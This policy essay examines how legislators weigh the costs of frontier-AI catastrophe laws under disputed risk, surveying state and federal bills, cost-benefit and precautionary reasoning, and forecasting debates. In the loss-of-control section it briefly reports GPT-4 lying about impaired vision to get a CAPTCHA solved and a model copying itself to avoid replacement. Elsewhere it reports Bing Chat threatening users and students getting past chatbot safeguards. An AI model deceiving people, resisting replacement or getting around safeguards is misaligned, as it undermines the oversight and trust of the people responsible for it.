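# How policymakers justify the costs of AI safety rules when the risk of catastrophe is disputed

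## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

Laws against AI catastrophes require the companies that build the most capable AI models to guard against events that could kill many people or destroy property on a very large scale. Complying takes money and time from the start, and many of the people who pay doubt that these events will ever happen. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a background paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a hearing that May, describes the risks of the most advanced models as "speculative and remote" for the moment, but says the consequences could be catastrophic or even existential. It then asks, "How should the Legislature weigh these risks?"

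The cost of safety rules is easier to assess for automated decision systems, the narrow tools that score job applicants, tenants or patients, because there are records of the harm they do. Starting in 2017, hundreds of US hospitals used a tool to predict sepsis, and researchers who checked it in 2021 found that it missed two thirds of cases. A legislator can weigh the cost of testing such a tool against the cases it has already missed. There is no such count for catastrophes, so legislators rely on forecasts, laboratory demonstrations and the opinions of experts who disagree with one another.

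### The main laws and bills

- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- August 2025: the European Union's AI Act began to apply its rules for general-purpose models.
- September 29, 2025: California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- December 19, 2025: New York's governor signed the RAISE Act.
- July 6, 2026: Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.
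- July 23, 2026: six members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act, which was still pending in December 2026.

The three state laws share one core template, to which Illinois adds a compulsory outside audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York reached the template in two steps. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts that the governor signed the act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The federal text may still change. One of its two lead sponsors was reportedly rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, according to *November 2026 US Tech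 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 supplies the definition that the later American measures follow. In the unofficial copy of the statute at AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one very bad incident. Very bad means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The incident must also involve the model in one of these ways:

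- it gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* opens its definition with the same words, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* reports that the amended New York law also uses California's definition. The vetoed SB 1047 set a lower threshold for damage. Its term, "critical harm", included mass casualties or losses of at least $500 million.

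The statutory definition specifies how severe the event must be but not how likely. "Foreseeable and material" sets no probability, so two legislators can vote for the same words while one puts the chance of disaster at one in ten and the other at one in a million. The definition also requires a single incident, so it mostly excludes harms that build up over many small events, such as mass manipulation by persuasive chatbots and the dependence of hospitals and banks on a few suppliers' models. The California committee's paper had discussed both under the heading of catastrophic risks.

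A frontier model usually means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need a criterion they can check, and they have mostly chosen the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 covers a general-purpose model if its training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The committee reasoned that progress has come mostly from using more resources in training, so frontier models are generally the ones that took the most computation. Computation is therefore a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for danger. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones. The laws reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, which the state laws define as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

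### Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control

Legislators say they fear three kinds of catastrophe, which SB 53's findings list as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

On weapons, the committee cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to see how much help a person without special training could get toward causing a pandemic. Within an hour they had worked around the safeguards and identified four candidate pathogens. The exercise tested access to information but not laboratory work, where much of the difficulty may lie. The committee also cited researchers who in 2022 took a system for designing medicines, reversed its objective so that it rewarded toxicity, and generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents within six hours. However, that was a specialized system, which a law about general-purpose models does not cover. SB 53 also excludes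 information that anyone could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, so applying the law is bound to raise disputes about how much a chatbot adds to what is already available.

The wording matters most for cyberattacks. The committee was concerned that models can find and exploit software weaknesses by themselves, which lowers the skill an attacker needs and puts targets such as power grids within reach of more people. But SB 53's clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, so it would seem to exclude a criminal who directs a model through each step of an intrusion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses most of California's definition but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so helping a human attacker can fall under the definition too.

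Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. The evidence in the committee's paper came from tests of models that are now old. In one test, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and told them it had impaired vision. In another, a model facing replacement copied its code onto the computer intended for its successor. These were research settings and no one was harmed. The committee reported considerable disagreement among experts about how far such behavior indicates a real danger, and attributed part of it to the small but growing body of evidence.

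### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by nearly 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this difficulty an "evidence dilemma", a term the California committee adopted. Lawmakers who act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or leave no time to prevent the harm if the models' capabilities jump suddenly.

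A safety rule is unnecessary if the danger it addresses is not real, and ineffective if the danger is real but the rule does little about it. Opponents of an AI safety bill therefore do not all dismiss the risk. Some may fear a catastrophe but think the bill would do little to prevent it. Newsom, for example, wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he vetoed SB 1047, partly because he thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

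### What a rule costs

Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act defines regulatory burden. The term is most useful when defined broadly, as all the costs of a rule, whoever bears them. Regulatory burden in this sense has five parts.

Compliance work is the most visible part of the cost of AI safety rules. Staff and consultants write safety plans, run assessments and prepare for audits. Delay is the time this work holds up a model's training or release. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began and a risk assessment before release. Legal exposure covers penalties and lawsuits, as well as the caution firms adopt for fear of them. Public spending pays for the officials who receive the reports and enforce the law. In California, SB 53 gives much of that work to the Office of Emergency Services. The last part is lost benefits, such as a medicine or a better wildfire forecast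 that a slower industry fails to produce.

Some of these parts are much harder to measure than others. A company can count the hours its lawyers bill, but nobody can observe a medicine that never appeared, and large cost estimates often rest on items of this second kind. Broadband Breakfast, in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), reports an estimate by the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. More than nine tenths of the estimate is therefore a forecast of benefits, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, and laws on catastrophe are only a small part of those.

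Both the chance of catastrophe and the largest cost of preventing it are therefore disputed.

### Who doubts, and why

A doubter is a person, firm or lawmaker who thinks the catastrophic risk is too small, or the evidence for it too weak, to justify the rule. Doubters hold different views, so an argument that answers one group's objections may not address another's.

Companies that must comply know more about their own models than any legislator does, which is a reason to take their doubts seriously, but they also have money at stake, which is a reason to discount those doubts. It is often hard to tell from a public position whether it reflects belief or interest. When SB 53 was before the Assembly, the trade association TechNet was among the groups that would oppose the bill unless it was amended, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.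 An association can take that position because its members think catastrophe is a fantasy or because they dislike one clause. Not all the companies are doubters. Anthropic, which develops frontier models and would have to comply, told California's advisers in March 2025 that governments could usefully require more openness about safety practices if they did so with a light touch.

Lawmakers who vote on AI safety rules are deciding how to spend other people's money to protect the public. Those with private doubts still have to decide what to do in case their doubts are mistaken, and they have to give reasons to constituents on both sides. The evidence dilemma is central for lawmakers because declining to vote for a rule also has consequences.

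Citizens pay for safety rules through higher prices or taxes, or wait longer for AI's benefits, and most of them had no say in the particular rule. They would also be among the casualties of a catastrophe. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Daily Herald quoted him as saying that the alternative was to let a handful of actors "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people." Citizens who doubt the risk will answer that the rule also pushes costs onto ordinary people. It is hard to infer from elections what citizens believe about catastrophe. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice, but those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills or jobs rather than catastrophes such as pandemics.

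People who doubt the risk also differ in whether they think the harm is impossible or only improbable. Suppose a rule would certainly prevent an incident that would do $1 billion in damage. Someone who thinks the incident is impossible puts its probability at zero, so the rule is worth nothing as protection and any cost is too high. Only evidence that the harm can happen would change this person's mind. Someone who thinks the incident is improbable may put its probability at one in a thousand each year. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, and the rule is worth having if it costs less than that. The argument with this person is about how improbable the harm is, how large the loss would be, and how much of the risk the rule removes.

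People who think the harm is impossible to estimate reject multiplying its probability by its magnitude. They may grant that a catastrophe could happen but deny that anyone has grounds for choosing a probability of one in a thousand over one in ten or one in a million. This objection matters in practice because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, calls for that calculation. The Act treats the mitigation of a model's risks as acceptable when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Whoever applies this test must consider the probability and magnitude of both, which is impossible without at least a rough probability.

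### Three positions

The advice that lawmakers receive falls into three broad positions:

- Act before the evidence is settled: lawmakers should impose protective duties now, because a catastrophe cannot be undone and proof of the danger may come too late to prevent it.
- Wait for demonstrated harm: lawmakers should hold back new duties until real damage shows what needs fixing, because rules based on conjecture have certain costs and may miss the true danger.
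- Begin with light rules that produce evidence: lawmakers should first require developers to disclose, test, report or undergo audits, so that later decisions about heavier rules rest on better knowledge.

Politicians do not always keep to one of them. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, defended it as early action. She said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, that it would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." But much of what the law requires is publication, incident reporting and audit, which someone who only wanted to find out how large the risk is could also support.

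## The case for acting before the evidence is settled

Edly-Allen's argument for early safeguards does not depend on a catastrophe being likely. A lawmaker can reasonably vote for protection against a disaster that will probably never happen if the loss would be large enough and the protection is cheap and effective.

### The expected-cost test

Let p be the probability that the disaster happens in a given year, L the loss if it does, r the fraction of the risk that a rule removes, and C what the rule costs each year. The rule then prevents an expected loss of p × r × L a year, and it pays if

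p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability, C / (r × L). If the true probability is higher than that, the rule is worth having.

The figures below are illustrative and based on a rule that costs $100 million a year, including the entire regulatory burden, and removes 10% of the risk.

| Loss if the disaster happens | Loss the rule would prevent if disaster were certain | Break-even probability per year |
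|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $100 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 1% |
| $10 trillion | $1 trillion | 0.01% |

SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic starting at about $1 billion. Even if a loss of that size were certain every year, the rule would save only as much as it cost. The case for early action therefore rests on disasters a hundred or ten thousand times worse than that minimum. A lawmaker who expects billion-dollar incidents and nothing worse has a good reason to vote against the rule.

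The test is useful in a dispute because the two sides do not have to agree on p. If the loss would be $10 trillion, the rule passes the test when p is above one in ten thousand per year. A legislator who puts p at one in ten and another who puts it at one in a thousand should both support the rule, while a third who puts it at one in a million should oppose it.

The law professor Cass Sunstein recommends this kind of reasoning when experts can agree on a range but not on a number. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation should go ahead because even the lowest estimate of its benefits exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is too wide to show whether a rule is worth its cost, as when a technology might bring anything from no benefit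 to trillions of dollars, and anything from no harm to extinction.

The result also depends heavily on r, the share of the risk that the rule removes, though r gets less attention than p. If the rule removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, every break-even probability in the table rises tenfold. Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security was about how much risk the bill would remove.

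### What precaution adds

The precautionary principle is meant for cases in which nobody can supply with confidence even the rough probability that the expected-cost test needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives standard examples of its weak and strong versions. The weak example is the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The strong example is the Wingspread statement of 1998, written by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out. Applied to AI, the strong version would require a developer to show that its model was safe,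 while the weak version would only stop a legislature from treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason to wait.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is compatible with the expected-cost test because its term "cost-effective" requires policymakers to consider cost. Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the strong version, accepts the weak one as sensible in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). But the weak version rules out only one bad argument for delay, so it does little to help a legislator choose between two bills.

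In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) argues for precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. First, people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Second, politicians delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits come much later. Third, risk, where we know the odds, differs from uncertainty, where we do not. The first two reasons are about people applying the expected-cost test badly, so a doubter who accepts the test can accept them too, but the third goes beyond the test.

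For decisions without odds, the usual cautious rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule it is far too timid. In an example from the encyclopedia, one option yields either 7 or 6 and the other yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

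- there are no reliable probabilities;
- the people choosing care little about gains above the minimum they can guarantee themselves;
- the options they reject could turn out unacceptably badly;
- the threats are realistic.

AI does not easily meet the condition about gains because, as Sunstein points out, eliminating its worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Maximin is therefore a poor argument for halting frontier development, but a much better one for an inexpensive rule that leaves nearly all the gains in place. Sunstein calls such cases trivial, since people should obviously pay $1 to avoid an uncertain catastrophe. That may make the theory less interesting to philosophers, but it doesn't weaken the case for a low-cost, effective bill. Where precautions require a real sacrifice, he suggests weighing how much worse the worst case is than the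 other bad outcomes against how much people would give up to avoid it. Policymakers can often judge both without any probabilities.

Another reason to act early is that some harms cannot be reversed. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that a reversible option has extra value when a decision-maker is uncertain now and may learn more later. For example, a government that is unsure whether to clear a rain forest can leave it standing and decide later, but it cannot undo the clearing. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, compares this kind of precaution to buying a financial option, a payment now for the ability to prevent the harm later. Once an AI developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall all the copies, whereas a legislature can repeal a reporting duty. The argument is weaker for heavy rules,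 because a company that moves its research abroad may not come back after a repeal.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, even though nobody knows the probability. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they consider a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal scope, so a state legislator cannot treat the duty as settled.

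### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a 2024 working paper by Shulman and Thornley, argues that the case for early action does not depend on an unusual moral view, such as a very strong concern for people who will live thousands of years from now. The paper applies the method US agencies use for road safety and pollution, and counts only American lives.

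"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Its probabilities come mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century or, if the risk is constant, 1.85% a decade. Such an event would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so by these estimates an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

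Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go to pandemic defenses, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Agencies value such a reduction by multiplying the expected lives saved by the value of a statistical life, which is derived from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount for benefits that arrive only at the end of the decade, the reduction is worth $646 billion. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million, a smaller discount and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman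 and Thornley think more realistic.

The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley say they lack room to defend it fully. They appeal instead to the reader's judgment, asking them to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They also call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They say the pandemic measures would pass a cost-benefit test based on the risk of another COVID-19 alone, but this does not make the AI measures more credible.

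Their figures can also be used to test the AI part separately. If 0.1 points of risk reduction is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of AI spending breaks even by lowering the chance of catastrophe over the decade by about one in 65,000. On Ord's estimate, that is roughly 0.15% of the AI risk, which seems a modest requirement. But someone who thinks Ord's estimate is a thousand times too high would reject the spending, because even removing the entire AI risk would be worth less than $10 billion. The method therefore persuades moderate doubters but not extreme ones. It is also of little use for small incidents. At $11.8 million a life, 50 deaths come to $590 million, less than the $1 billion at which the illustrative rule could not pay for itself.

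In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums. He starts from COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

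His model has one person, who stands for society as a whole, divide income between consumption and preventing a single extinction risk. The baseline inputs are:

- a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years if nobody spends anything;
- half of that risk is removable by spending;
- a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption;
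- future generations have no weight.

In the March 2025 draft, the best level of spending with these inputs is 15.8% of GDP each year. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average best level was 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1% was best in about 65% of the runs, and spending nothing was best in 33%, typically because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Lowering the baseline risk from 1% to 0.1% reduces the best level of spending to zero.

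These percentages are probably too high. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and, in the model, lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values removing the entire 1% at 1.2 years of GDP, so this reduction is worth about 0.4 years, a quarter of its cost. The draft seems to compare one year's lost consumption with the safety gained from ten years of spending. In the model, it is optimal to spend nothing when a certain product falls below one. That product is 3 in the baseline, but if the factor of ten is an error, it is 0.3 and optimal spending is zero. The simulations use the same equations, so any such error would affect them too.

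Jones's estimate of how much people should be willing to pay to eliminate the risk still holds, and it is large even for selfish people. But it doesn't show whether any safety measure is worth buying. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove a quarter of a 1% risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would remove 0.1 percentage points, which makes the same reduction in risk about 28 times cheaper. Neither paper measures what safety spending achieves, and the difference between their assumptions matters as much as any disagreement about the probability of disaster.

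Both papers also concern spending, so a legislator applying them to regulation has to account for the benefits of AI that a rule might delay. Jones assumes that AI will be developed. In earlier work, he weighed the growth AI might bring against a one-time risk of it killing everyone. He reports that, in that analysis, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality.

### Why the evidence may understate the danger

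The calculations so far use the available evidence as it is. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this evidence is skewed, so lawmakers who insist on a lot of it will systematically neglect some risks. They were responding to people such as Newsom and Representative Zoe Lofgren. Newsom wrote in his veto of SB 1047 that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Lofgren and colleagues had told him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models.

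"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" identifies six biases in the evidence on AI risk, three of which bear directly on catastrophe. One is that companies disclose selectively. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Nobody was hurt, but outside researchers lost a chance to learn from the failure. Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet, since lawyers advise them that an engineer's written warning can later help a plaintiff in court.

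A second bias is to give more weight to harms that have happened before. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before the one that killed its crew in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say that this record was one reason engineers neglected warnings. A long run without accidents is weak evidence about a rare failure. If a disaster has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

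The third is that industry is deeply involved in the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also looked at an article in which 17 researchers called for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Five of the 17, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose.

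The remaining biases matter more for harms other than catastrophe. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they catch a model's open slurs more readily than its subtle prejudices. They come from a narrow range of countries and backgrounds. They also tend to value performance, which was the dominant value expressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019. These biases give reason to think that science has overlooked discrimination or harm in poorer countries, but little reason to think it has overlooked the risk of pandemics or loss of control.

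Missing evidence does not show how large the risk is. If companies hide their failures, the true danger is probably greater than the public record suggests, but nobody can say by how much. Developers may also have a reason to overstate the danger, since a reputation for alarmingly powerful models can attract attention and investment. Casper and colleagues argue for acting immediately only on rules about how developers work, such as duties to document and report, which would help to produce the missing evidence. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what developers may do with their systems.

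### Tobacco and fossil fuels as precedents

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay overdue regulation. They draw on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who found this pattern in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. To illustrate the resemblance to the AI debate, they print three unattributed quotations and ask readers to guess the source of each. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" about tobacco, and another is from Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. The third is from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues about SB 1047.

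Opponents of AI safety rules who call the evidence too weak do sound like the tobacco industry, but the resemblance is only limited evidence against them. Anyone who thinks the evidence is too weak will use similar words, and an argument made in bad faith in one dispute may be sound in another. The more important comparison is how strong the evidence was at the time. Tobacco is a poor precedent for acting on a harm that has not yet occurred, because the industry was denying evidence that already existed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and researchers could count the deaths.

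The ozone layer and the early years of climate science are closer to AI, because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it. Their predictions came from a physical theory of how the damage would occur, which they could check against measurements of the atmosphere. AI researchers have no comparable theory that yields the probability of a catastrophe. Every year of delay on smoking or emissions also added to the damage, while a year of delay on preventing a single catastrophic incident does harm only if the incident happens that year or the delay makes it harder to prevent later.

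The AI industry also differs from tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous. Jones lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who have warned that AI could be catastrophic. Their warnings make a coordinated campaign of denial less plausible, though a company can warn about AI in general and still oppose a particular bill.

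Past cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that came true. The philosopher Daniel Steel tried to correct for this by examining cases that critics had cited as excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he found that often no regulation had followed, and that any regulation that did follow was mostly limited, did little damage and was fairly easy to reverse. One supposed example of excess was a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel concludes that governments err more often by delaying than by acting too soon, particularly when an influential group gains in the short term and the harm is uncertain or far away.

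His conclusion is better evidence for early action than tobacco, because he considered the failures on both sides, but it mostly supports modest precautions. Genetically modified crops and nuclear power support early action less well. Scholars once used both to illustrate why governments should guard against the worst case, but Sunstein says the examples now look "badly out of date". He adds that strict rules on modified crops might deprive very poor people of cheap food.

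### Pascal's mugging

Critics of AI safety rules compare the expected-cost test to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises him an enormous reward the next day. Pascal does not believe him. But however small a chance Pascal gives the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. The critics object that an advocate of safety rules can likewise describe a disaster so large that even a tiny probability of it justifies any expense.

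*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, treats harm that lasts forever as infinite. An infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. But the same reasoning applies to precautions. If a safety rule had even a tiny chance of delaying an AI system that would have stopped a fatal pandemic, the rule's expected harm would also be infinite. With infinite expected harm on both sides, policymakers cannot use the calculation to decide whether to adopt the rule.

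Using finite numbers avoids the infinities, but when the probability is minute and the loss is immense, the result depends almost entirely on guesses such as the value of a life. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, applied this approach to the fear that a particle collider called RHIC might destroy the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how he valued human extinction at $600 trillion, starting from $50,000 a life and doubling the total as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. He found that the collider had a net cost of $100 million and might not be worth running. The article objects that his analysis is fragile. If Posner had used the Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million a life, his value for extinction would have been more than 200 times higher.

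The better defense is to cap the loss. At $11.8 million each, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $3,900 trillion. If a disaster would kill them all, the illustrative rule that costs $100 million and removes 10% of the risk breaks even when the chance of that disaster is about one in four million a year. With the loss capped there, an advocate cannot lower that threshold by describing a worse disaster, and a person who thinks the chance is below it can consistently reject the rule.

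An advocate could justify costlier rules by counting all the people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley advise governments not to base policy on this argument. They say it "overshoots" because it would require people today to make extreme sacrifices for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

With a ceiling in place, the usual argument for AI rules differs from Pascal's mugging. Its supporters mostly put the risk at a few percent or more, rather than claiming that a one-in-a-billion risk justifies any sacrifice. Jones cites a survey of over 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but that is a disagreement about evidence. However, a sponsor who admits that a bill would hardly reduce the risk, and defends it only by the size of the disaster, is making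 the same argument as the mugger.

### Whether precaution forbids the precaution

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle is that they forbid everything. Regulation carries its own risks, so a principle that prohibits risky steps also prohibits regulating. *Precautions & nature* describes the principle as "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between." On this view, the principle seems to give advice only because people look at some dangers and ignore the rest. For example, a rule that slows the release of an AI model may delay a new medicine or a tool that finds security holes before criminals do. If the Wingspread burden of proof applied to legislation, a bill's sponsor would have to prove the bill harmless before it could pass.

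It is sometimes unclear which option is the cautious one. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which officials can treat a dying lake with a chemical that might save it but will certainly harm animals that drink the water. Maximin favors doing nothing, because adding the chemical could leave both a dead lake and harmed animals. Minimax regret, another cautious rule, compares options by how much worse each could turn out than the alternative would have, and it favors adding the chemical.

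Philosophers also disagree about whether the precautionary principle is logically coherent. Stewart (2021), in *General Cautions about Precaution*, describes a dispute in which Martin Peterson argued that precautionary rules conflict with attractive principles of rational choice, and Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's assumptions are too restrictive.

Lawmakers can apply the precautionary principle only to catastrophes, and consider those a rule might cause as well as those it might prevent. A duty to publish a safety plan costs money and may slow a company down, but it is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so the principle gives little reason to oppose it. A long ban on training frontier models might cause one if it let a less careful developer abroad take the lead or delayed a defense against an engineered virus. The ban's sponsors therefore could not rely on precaution alone.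 They would have to show that the catastrophe they hoped to prevent was worse or more likely than those the ban might cause.

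## The case for waiting for demonstrated harm

People who would wait for demonstrated harm want the sponsor of any costly AI rule, not just a ban on frontier training, to show that it is justified. Some doubt that anyone can estimate the risk, and some accept the risk but think there are better defenses against it. Others worry mainly about what government must prove before it restricts people, how officials might use a power to halt models, and whether a mistaken rule would ever be repealed. A lawmaker can accept any of these arguments without the rest.

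### Estimates of extinction risk

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to basing policy on the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can try to persuade a skeptic in three ways, none of which works for AI.

The usual way to estimate a risk is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Human extinction through AI has no reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

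A forecaster can also derive a probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often very large ones should occur. AI risk depends on future technology and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

The remaining basis for estimating the risk is personal judgment, perhaps backed by a record of past success. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", who specialize in forecasting rather than AI, tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was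 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think these estimates of extinction risk are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives forecasters an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that then happens, but hardly penalizes them for overestimating rare events. An unsure forecaster therefore does best to choose a number near the top of the plausible range.

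They go too far in saying that nobody could detect such overestimates. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a second one who differs only in never giving a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which one is better, but this assumes that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation on otherwise the same assumptions gives about 100,000 forecasts, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. The objection about reference classes still holds, because a good score on a thousand questions about earthquakes and coups would be little evidence of skill at predicting human extinction.

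### What follows if nobody can estimate the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible, rather than do nothing until estimates of the risk improve. They also want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they expect would increase the risk of extinction.

Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, objected in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would increase it. He is right, because a prediction that restrictions would raise the risk of extinction also has no reference class or track record behind it.

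Leaving the law unchanged also requires an assumption about the risk. For a disaster that would kill every American, the previous section's illustrative $100 million rule breaks even at a probability of about one in four million a year. A legislator who says the rule costs more than it is worth is claiming that the probability is lower than that. Someone who thinks no estimate of the probability is meaningful has no basis for this claim.

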